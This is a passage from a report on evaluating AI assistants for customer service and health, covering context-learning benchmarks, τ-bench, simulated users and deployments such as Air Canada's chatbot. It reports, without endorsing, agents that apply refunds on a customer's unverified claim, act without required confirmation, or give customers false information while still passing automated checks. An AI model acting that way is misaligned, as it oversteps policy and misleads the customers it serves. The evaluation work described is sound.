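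Moss and colleagues explain the radiologist's case by saying that the model had merged information about many kinds of patients, but the quotation they print doesn't show what the first request contained. The radiologist may have left out the patient's age and sex, in which case the chatbot should have asked for them. If the request did include them, the chatbot ignored them. A buyer needs to test separately whether the chatbot asks for missing facts and whether it uses the facts it is given.

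The participants had found ways to cope. Some kept a separate conversation for each project or client, or used different tools for different kinds of work. Others asked only for a rough draft. The analyst requested eight sentences and edited them down to the two or three a newsletter needed. Several used the tools mainly for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as brainstorming or lesson plans.

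These habits make the tools useful, but they leave the worker to keep the contexts apart. The retailer can't rely on its customers to do this, because they won't open a new conversation for each order.

Fifteen interviews can show that such failures happen in several kinds of work and how people get around them, but not how often the failures happen, which tools are worst, or whether the newest models still make the same mistakes. The participants were all frequent users, so the study missed people who had given up on AI. The interviewers also asked for each person's most frustrating and most delightful experiences, which brings out memorable cases rather than typical ones.

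### Can developers store the context?

Developers mostly respond to these problems by giving models more material. They lengthen the input a model can read, save past conversations, and add retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and attaches the relevant ones to a request. They also expect stronger models to use this material better. For example, Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes a new model that accepts a million tokens, was trained on more data than its predecessor, and is meant to cope with "messy context spread across many files".

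There is some evidence of progress. Tencent reports that in its internal tests of Hy3, its previous model, the rate of problems in multi-turn conversations fell from 17.4% to 7.9%, and the rate of made-up statements fell from 12.5% to 5.4%.

Moss and colleagues reply that people work out what is relevant as they deal with each other, and that the answer can change from one moment to the next, so context is not a stock of facts. This view is common in the social sciences. Artists designing a game, for example, may base early private sketches on other companies' protected images but may not carry those images into later stages of production. The rules for using the same files depend on the stage of work and the audience.

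The two positions overlap more than this suggests. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some newer features, such as Anthropic's memory for teams, let users specify which project a piece of information belongs to. They also propose that developers set time limits on stored facts and have the tool ask whether an old fact is still true. If someone who was saving for a house deposit six months ago asks for investment advice, the tool could first ask whether they are still saving for it.

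The disagreement is over how much storing knowledge of the setting can help. If the developers are right, a model with all the necessary material in its input should use it correctly, and extra material should do little harm. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Learning new rules from supplied material

CL-bench, a benchmark by Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests the first prediction. Experts wrote 500 sets of material containing knowledge that is unlikely to be in models' training data, such as the laws of an invented country. The material includes everything a model needs to solve the benchmark's 1,899 tasks. Without the material, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

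In February 2026, ten models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. A related benchmark, *CL-bench Life* (2026), uses everyday material such as group chats and fitness records. In April its best model solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Newer models have passed both records, though not by much:

| Model, September 2026 | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
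|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| Small Qwen model, before extra training | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| The same small model, after extra training | 24.6% | 13.8% |

These scores come from *Learning to Learn from Context* and don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better. Tencent helped create CL-bench, so it had good reason to work on this skill when it built Hy4-preview.

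The scores understate the quality of the answers, because a model must meet every requirement of a task to get any credit. A CL-bench task has 16.6 requirements on average. A model that met each one independently with a probability of 90% would solve only about 17% of such tasks (0.9^16.6). *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on CL-bench Life. The models solved 14.6% of the tasks on average, but the paper's figures imply that they met about 70% of the individual requirements.

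The usefulness of a nearly right answer depends on what is missing. A refund clerk could add a missing order number in seconds, but might not notice that a legally required step was absent. In one CL-bench task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and demanded a command to bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. But the alternative it offered left out the drone's number, the destination and the airspace request that the manual required.

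Better access to the material does not seem to solve the problem. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve methods of retrieving, reorganizing or checking the material on CL-bench, and found limited gains over supplying all of it. It also found that the task or its material explicitly stated 71.6% of the requirements, and that only 0.4% had no basis in either. *From Context to Skills* (2026) did somewhat better by having models first extract reusable instructions from the material, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8%.

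Training has helped more. The small model in the table gained almost 11 points from practice on about 10,000 generated questions and now matches a model nearly 70 times its size. That supports the developers' view that better models will close part of the gap. But the small model gained only about half as much on the everyday material, which is closer to what a refund desk receives.

Both benchmarks show that storing the right facts is not enough for the models tested. But they don't settle the argument with the social scientists, because they supply everything the model needs and so can't show what happens when nobody has recorded the deciding fact.

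### Long inputs and similar facts

The second prediction was that extra material should do little harm. On CL-bench every model solved fewer tasks as the input grew, but longer material may also be harder. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) separated the two by keeping the questions the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. (Chroma uses "context rot" for this decline in accuracy with length, not for outdated information.)

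In one experiment, Chroma hid the answer to a question in a long text. The answer was a sentence about the best writing tip the narrator had received from a college classmate. Chroma also added up to four similar sentences, which described other tips: one from a professor, the classmate's worst, one from a high-school classmate, and one the narrator no longer thought was the best. Adding one of these sentences lowered accuracy, and adding all four lowered it further. The effect grew with the length of the text.

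For the retailer, the first sentence resembles another customer's file and the last resembles an outdated policy. But in the results that Chroma analysed in detail, the sentences about the worst tip and the high-school tip misled models most often, so the experiment provides little evidence about outdated facts in particular.

Chroma also asked 306 questions about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. It gave the models either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did better with the short version. Letting them reason at length before answering helped, but they still did worse with the whole history.

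The models also failed in different ways. In the experiment with similar sentences, GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude models tended to answer that they could not find the information. With the long histories, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that the dates it needed were missing, although they were there. On a refund desk, a confident wrong answer would lead the desk to pay or refuse the wrong person, and a false report of a missing date would annoy a customer who had already supplied it.

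Chroma works on retrieval, so it benefits if buyers conclude that they should select material instead of supplying everything. The 18 models it tested are also old now, so the effect may have shrunk, but a retailer can easily check for it by adding irrelevant documents to cases the assistant already gets right.

### Requests that leave something out

Users often omit facts that would change the answer. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,580 questions from five widely used benchmarks and judged 18% of them incomplete. Many more were open-ended. The answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, is different for someone who is pregnant.

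They then used language models to write the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, and compared three pairs of models on 1,881 questions. The human and model graders agreed with each other 3 to 10 percentage points more often when they could see the context. The context could also change which model won. Without it, the models' default answers tended to suit people who were Western, well paid, and young or middle-aged.

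This study also used old models, and it did not test whether a model would ask for missing information. It is more directly relevant to grading. A grader who doesn't know that the retailer waives the limit for late parcels may reward a polite, well-written refusal, so the retailer should give its graders the same local facts it gives the assistant.

### Rules stated several messages earlier

A user may also have supplied the fact earlier in the conversation. In one of Qi and colleagues' tasks, a user pasted in fifty chess games and mentioned not being comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation.

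Qi and colleagues found that for more than 80% of the requirements in CL-bench Life, the final request contained less than 60% of the requirement's main words. The models met 67% of these requirements and 81% of the others. Counting shared words is a rough way to measure what a request leaves unsaid, and the requirements with less overlap may be harder for other reasons. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that performance drops sharply when a task's requirements emerge over several turns.

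Having the models list the user's requirements, including those from earlier messages, before answering and then check their drafts against the list raised the share of tasks solved from 14.6% to 21.0%. In a closer analysis of one model, most of the improvement came before the checking stage, and the largest part came from fixed instructions that told the model, for example, to read later corrections and include every item that qualifies. A retailer could try similar instructions at little cost, but it would have to measure the result because the models still failed almost four tasks in five.

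### Four tests for the refund desk

The retailer can test each of these weaknesses by changing one thing in requests that the assistant handles correctly. If the assistant then makes a mistake, the change probably caused it, especially if the mistake recurs when the retailer repeats the run.

The first step is to check that the test cases depend on local knowledge. If the assistant can decide a refund correctly without seeing the retailer's policy, that request doesn't show whether it uses the policy. *Learning to Learn from Context* checks for this by asking each question with and without the document. The team kept a question only if answers met at least 60% of the requirements with the document, at most 30% without it, and at least 40 percentage points more with it than without. About a third of the generated questions failed at first.

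**An outdated and a current policy.** Suppose the retailer cut its return period from 60 days to 30 on 1 September, and the old period still applies to earlier purchases. The assistant receives both policies, with their dates. All the test customers want to return something after 40 days. Half bought it in August and half in October, and only the August customers should get a refund.

An assistant that always applies the newest document fails the August cases, and one that always picks the more generous document fails the October cases. An assistant may also mix the two documents, for instance by applying the right period with the wrong postage rule. If the assistant succeeds when it sees only the policy that applies, the retailer can use ordinary code to select the policy by purchase date.

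**Two customers' files.** The retailer gives the assistant the files of two customers with similar orders and asks about one customer. Each file contains details that the other lacks, such as an address or a delivery date. Any use of the other customer's details is a failure. The retailer should score disclosure separately from the decision, because the assistant can reach the right decision and still reveal the other customer's address.

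Some questions should have an answer only in the second file, and the assistant should respond to these by saying that it doesn't have the information. A law firm could run the same test with invented files for two clients. Either organisation should also repeat the test on the complete system, since a search tool can fetch the wrong file before the model has read anything. Where the assistant never needs both files, a permission check in the software is safer than an instruction to keep them apart.

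The decision on a late return may depend on when the parcel arrived. To test whether the assistant notices a missing fact, the retailer removes that date from everything the assistant can consult. The assistant should ask for the date or pass the case to a clerk. If it decides anyway, it fails the test even if its decision matches the clerk's, because a guess between refund and refusal will often be right by luck.

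The retailer also has to run the same cases with the date included. Otherwise an assistant that asks every customer for the delivery date would get a perfect score. Asking for a date already in the file counts as a failure, and so does asking for something irrelevant.

**Facts revealed in stages.** The retailer writes each request in two forms. In one, the customer gives all the facts in a single message. In the other, the customer gives the same facts over four scripted messages, with a condition near the start ("I want store credit, not cash") and a correction near the end ("sorry, it was the other order"). The assistant fails if it forgets the condition, sticks to its first answer after the correction, or decides before it has the facts.

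Suppose the retailer does this with 100 exceptions to policy and gets these invented results:

| | Right in stages | Wrong in stages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in one message | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Wrong in one message | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

Only the 22 requests whose result changed between the two forms help compare them. If the form made no difference, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 4 would occur in only about 0.4% of such tests. The retailer can therefore be fairly sure that this assistant performs worse when the facts are revealed in stages.

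The difference in error rates also changes the decision. If customers filled in a complete form, the error rate of 20% would mean 4.4 minutes per request under the earlier assumptions about staff time, and the assistant would pass, just within the limit of 4.5. If they told their story bit by bit, the error rate of 34% would mean 6.1 minutes, and it would fail. The retailer could introduce such a form, or have the assistant restate all the facts before it decides, and then test again with new cases.

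The test should include a few requests that no document answers. For example, a flood may close the local post office, and a customer may ask for an exception that no manager has considered. The social scientists' point holds here however many documents the retailer stores, because the rule doesn't exist until a manager decides. The assistant passes if it refers the request to a manager and fails if it invents a policy.

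## Testing with customers: repeated runs, simulated users and the record in customer service

The four tests above use prewritten messages and mostly score each request once. At a service desk, customers react to what the assistant writes, and many of them bring the same problem, so the assistant has to handle it correctly repeatedly.

### Repeated runs of the same request

Suppose two assistants both handle 90% of refund requests correctly. Assistant A has a 90% chance of success on every request. Assistant B always succeeds on 90% of the requests and always fails on the other 10%, perhaps because it misreads one clause of the policy. If the retailer runs each request only once, it will see a success rate of about 90% for both and won't be able to tell them apart.

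*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that separates them, called pass^k ("pass hat k"). It is the probability that a system succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate runs, averaged over the tasks. Researchers who test code generation instead use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one run | 90% | 90% |
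| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Pass@k suits work where someone can keep the best of several attempts, as Sumner could with the Bun code, but a customer gets only one answer.

Pass^8 shows how mistakes are spread across requests rather than how many to expect, since both assistants would make about 1,000 mistakes in the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests. The spread affects the remedy. The retailer can look for the tenth of requests that Assistant B gets wrong and send them to clerks. Assistant A's mistakes don't fall in a group that can be removed this way, and two customers with identical late parcels may get opposite answers.

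To estimate either measure, the tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. With C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*, the estimates for one task are:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Suppose the assistant succeeds in 6 of 8 runs of a request. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Only two runs failed, so every group of four contains a success and pass@4 is 100%. A vendor could quote 100% and a sceptic 21% from the same eight runs. Raising the observed 75% success rate to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

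If a vendor publishes only an average success rate, *m*, a buyer can work out that pass^k lies between *m*^k and *m*. Assistants A and B are at the two ends of this range. Unlike the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, pass^k is zero for an agent that fails every time.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for a variety of requests. In 400 test conversations, the retailer could run 50 requests eight times each or 400 requests once. For Assistant A, both plans estimate the average success rate to within about 3 percentage points. For Assistant B, running a request eight times gives no more information than running it once, so the 50-request plan has a margin of about 8 points. The retailer doesn't know in advance which kind of assistant it has, so it should run many requests once and repeat a random subset of them.

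### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues built their benchmark at Sierra, a company that develops customer service agents. It covers 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task has four parts:

- A simulated user, which is a language model with private instructions about who the customer is and what the customer wants.
- Tools with which the agent can look up and change records, for example to cancel an order.
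- A written policy that the agent must follow.
- A check of the database at the end, which must match the one correct outcome exactly.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If both aren't possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. However the conversation goes, the agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the water bottle and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

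This check is fast and needs no grader, but it is incomplete. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that made the return without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still pass. An agent that told the customer something false would also pass, provided the database and the required figures were correct.

They also ran the tests without giving the agent the policy. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. Most of its retail successes therefore needed only common sense, so they are weak evidence that an agent can apply a shop's unusual rules.

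Yao and colleagues traced 36 failures on the retail tasks to GPT-4o. In 55% of them, the agent got a detail wrong, such as choosing the wrong lamp for an exchange, or gave the customer wrong information or left some out. In 25%, it took the wrong kind of action. In 19%, it dealt with only part of a request, for example by correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them.

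### Scores from 2024 to December 2026

In 2024 GPT-4o had the best scores, at 61.2% on the retail tasks and 35.2% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. That is low, but it would have been about 2% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it. GPT-4o was therefore between the two imaginary assistants, dependable on some tasks and erratic or consistently unsuccessful on others.

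Some of these tests have become too easy for newer models. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support for telephone customers, who also have to do things themselves, such as change a setting on the phone. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the models of 2025 scored 18 to 25 points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. The highest score listed in Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom* is now 99.1%, achieved by JT-35B-Flash. It is not one of the strongest general models, which suggests that the test no longer separates the best models from good ones.

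*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) is a harder test that simulates a bank with 698 internal documents. A task requires 18.6 of them on average, and many of the agent's tools appear only in the documents, so the agent must find those tools before using them. The simulated customers follow conditional rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, the customer reports finding one in a jacket pocket.

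| Date | Best success rate in one run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 25.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 37.4% | Barres |
| December 2026 | 51.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The May figure comes from Barres, who helped build the benchmark. The latest comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Qwen3.8 Max leads two other models by less than a point. The best score has doubled in nine months, although the testers may have used somewhat different setups. In March the best pass^4 was 13.4%. Artificial Analysis lists only the average for Qwen3.8 Max, so its pass^4 could be anywhere from 7% to 51%.

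Even when Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score in March rose only to 39.7%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. Some agents also believed customers too readily. In one task, the bank's system showed that a disputed payment was still under review, but the customer insisted that the bank had approved all the disputes, and many agents applied the credits without checking. The retailer can test for this by having a simulated customer claim that "your colleague already agreed to the refund".

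Speech makes the work harder still. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in spoken conversations with accents, background noise and interruptions. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions, while text agents that reason before answering completed about 85%. The voice agents often misheard a name or an email address, so they could not confirm who the caller was or continue with the task. A retailer that tests an agent by text and then deploys it by telephone would miss these failures in testing.

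Tests from different companies show that conversation makes tasks harder for agents. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Salesforce, which sells customer management software, tested agents on 19 kinds of business task in sales and service. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when they received all the information in one message, and 35% when they had to ask for it over several messages. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller now. The benchmark also tests whether agents protect confidential information, which the τ-bench database check cannot measure.

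Low scores on such benchmarks sometimes result from errors in the benchmark. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictions in the policy. A flawless agent could therefore have scored as low as 52%. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, with help from audits by Amazon and others. A buyer who sees a poor score on the airline tasks should find out which version the tester used.

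### How simulated users differ from people

In all these benchmarks, a language model plays the customer. In the banking test, two experienced annotators checked 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake that could have prevented success. This shows the simulator mostly follows its instructions, but a customer who follows instructions perfectly may be unlike a real one.

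Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared human and simulated customers. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2 throughout, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, and most of the general-purpose simulators gave it a higher score than people did. The table shows how GPT-4o, as the customer, differed from the participants.

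| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, whereas a person might begin by asking for help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, simulators politely tried something else instead of complaining as people did. Zhou and colleagues say this behavior creates an "easy mode" for the agent.

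Participants often disagreed with the database check about whether a conversation had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partly successful. These disagreements largely cancel out in the totals. The figures imply that participants were satisfied with about 68% of conversations, close to the 63.6% that passed the check.

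Neither verdict is enough by itself. A customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids, or report a failure when the agent correctly refuses one. Faulty tasks probably also account for some of the disagreement. The retailer should therefore record separately whether the decision was correct and whether the customer thought the problem was solved.

### Which customers a simulator resembles

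In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined who the real customers are. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent in the retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap that a buyer could easily mistake for a difference between two agents.

They then chose 18 tasks of graded difficulty and had people in four countries complete them. Because of how they chose the tasks, the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which is not far off, but the average conceals a difference between two groups:

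| Customers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Simulated | 50% |
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% |

The simulator's average success rate was almost exactly right for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people aged 55 or over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The researchers recruited participants by race and dialect together, so the study can't show how much of the gap comes from wording. Differences between participants of similar age in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and could be due to chance.

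Simulated runs both underestimated and overestimated the agent's success with people. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. Selection explains part of this gap, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. Selection doesn't explain why, of the tasks on which the agent had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded on only 39.0% with people.

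Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who was responsible. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People caused 62.2% of the failures in the conversations they took part in, through misunderstandings or by following only some of their instructions. An engineer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might overlook the need to help confused customers.

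Both studies used volunteers who were acting out someone else's problem, which may make the agent look worse than it is. A participant might forget an item on an instruction sheet, but a customer with a broken kettle is unlikely to forget what they want refunded. On the other hand, real customers may be angrier, or may lie. Yao and colleagues argue that the agent should cope with customers' mistakes anyway, because real customers vary widely in skill and knowledge.

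### Making simulators more realistic

Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt, based on their findings, that told the simulator to behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to those of people, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates matched those of people less well.

Simulators can also be trained on real conversations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review, describes research in which simulators trained this way substantially lowered the assistants' scores, and interprets this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators had hidden. However, a lower score does not prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that assistants did worse with each of four specialised simulators than with people, and attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One of the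 four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that small models trained to imitate real customers performed well, while conversations from a larger model that was only given a prompt scored very low for realism. A retailer with years of chat records could train a small model in the same way, but it would have to remove personal details first. The experimenters suspect that removing them made their own conversations seem less realistic.

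### Combining simulated and real customers at the refund desk

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The retailer can combine the two with prediction-powered inference, the method described earlier for correcting a model grader, by treating the simulated conversations as predictions and the human ones as trusted measurements.

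Suppose the assistant succeeds in 84% of 400 simulated conversations. On another 60 requests, chosen at random, it succeeds 51 times with the simulator (85%) and 45 times with people (75%). The simulator therefore overstates success by about 10 points, and subtracting these from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 74%.

The correction removes the bias but adds no precision in this example. If 12 of the 60 requests turned out differently with the simulator than with people, the 95% margin is about ±12 points, slightly wider than the ±11 points from the 60 human conversations alone. The simulator would have to match people on individual requests, not just on average, before it could replace many of the human conversations.

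Simulation is still useful for finding faults cheaply. The retailer can run a request hundreds of times with a simulated customer who is impatient, gives the wrong order number or changes their mind, and repeat the whole set after every update. In 2024 a τ-bench retail conversation cost about $0.61 for the assistant and simulated customer together. But to estimate how often the assistant will succeed with its customers, the retailer needs to test it with people who resemble them in age, dialect and experience. Even then, the test ends when the conversation does, so it can't show who contacts the shop again a week later.

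### Air Canada, Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Three well-known cases show what can go wrong after deployment. None of the companies published the tests it had run beforehand, so any statement about what a better test would have found is conjecture.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for the false statement, rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

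A check of the final database would have missed this error, because the chatbot gave a wrong answer without changing any records. Someone would have had to compare its answers with the policy page. One question about late claims would have been enough if the chatbot gave this answer every time, but if it did so 1% of the time, asking the question eight times would have had only about an 8% chance of revealing the error. The case shows that a company may have to pay for what its chatbot promises, but it is not clear evidence about language models, because the airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was.

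In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. Bloomberg and other news organisations reported in August that the bank had reversed the cuts and apologised. The bank said its assessment had not adequately accounted for all the relevant business considerations.

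The bank's mistake was its staffing forecast, and the bot may have answered callers well. No simulated conversation could have tested that forecast. The bank could have randomly sent some callers to the bot and the rest straight to staff, then counted the staff time spent on each original problem, including repeat calls. This would have separated the bot's effect from any general rise in calls. The bank has not released the figures needed to tell whether such a trial would have changed its decision.

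In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. According to Klarna, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, customers were as satisfied as with human agents, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

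These statements can both be true if the assistant did well on simple questions, which dominate an average, and badly on difficult ones. Separate results for each kind of request might have shown this in the first month. Alternatively, quality may have fallen later, or customers may simply have wanted a person. Klarna kept the assistant, although commentators often say the company abandoned AI. In late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 agents.

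### Gains when AI assists staff

The best evidence of benefit in customer service comes from AI that suggests replies while a person decides what to send. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company that introduced such a tool gradually, so they could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

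Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. Customers were also more polite and asked for a manager less often, which no test on stored messages could have measured.

The tool used an early GPT model, so a current one might help more. But the agents could ignore a bad suggestion, and the study can't show what would happen if the company removed those agents. For the refund desk, the study supports a version in which clerks approve each decision, and suggests that the retailer should measure new and experienced clerks separately.

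Companies report larger gains in 2026. According to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), AI tools cut the time L’Oréal's staff spend on a case by 64%. To issue a discount code, an adviser used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a request. Customers of L’Oréal's YSL Beauty and Kiehl's brands can also use the tools to track orders and get answers.

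A saving of that size is plausible given how clumsy the old process was, and little can go wrong with a discount code that an adviser has asked for. But handling time, like the refund clerks' time at the desk, can fall while complaints rise. L'Oréal's figure would be stronger evidence if it came with the share of cases that customers reopened and a comparison with advisers who did not yet have the tools.

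## Testing with patients and clinicians: the evidence from health

L'Oréal's figures had no comparison group. Medical researchers usually test new treatments with randomised trials, and they have begun to test language models the same way. They randomly assign some participants to use the model, while the others work as they normally would. These trials show how much a model's ability benefits the people it is meant to help.

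### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a trial of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

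The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Chatbot users could exchange as many messages as they liked, whereas ChatGPT Health had to answer a single message in the test that OpenAI disputed.

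Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
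| Participant chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was mentioned fell by 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the final answer. Even when a relevant condition came up in the conversation, at most about half of the participants named one in their final answer.

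The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

The scoring may exaggerate how far participants fell below the models' own results. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model may well name more when someone asks it directly. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group is fairer, because both groups filled in the same form.

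The choice of care usually matters more to a patient than the name of the illness, and the chatbots made no detectable difference to how often people chose correctly. About 43% of all answers were right, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Each group gave 600 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points. The models were also part of the problem, because on their own they chose the right care in only 56.3% of cases. A user who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong almost half the time.

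On their website, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing care, where the groups did about equally well.

### What the transcripts showed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts the model needed, and in 9 of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. One participant, playing someone with gallstones, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

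The models also made mistakes. In two conversations the model gave a good answer and then added wrong suggestions when the participant supplied more detail. In two others it focused mainly on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One participant in Britain received part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two participants described the cinema headache to GPT-4o in very similar messages. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was right because the scenario describes bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency. However, only the participant who got the right advice said the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important difference. But both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can also mean meningitis, so GPT-4o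 should at least have asked another question before recommending rest.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions, and they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants named afterwards, 38.7% were right. One participant trusted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

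Thirty transcripts are too few to show how often each problem occurs, and they don't explain why the control group did better at naming conditions. A health website may help by listing several conditions with their symptoms, whereas a chatbot works from what the person mentions, but the trial did not test this explanation.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the result

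Developers often cite scores on medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of such exam questions, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The models usually scored above 60%. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. Overall, the models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results.

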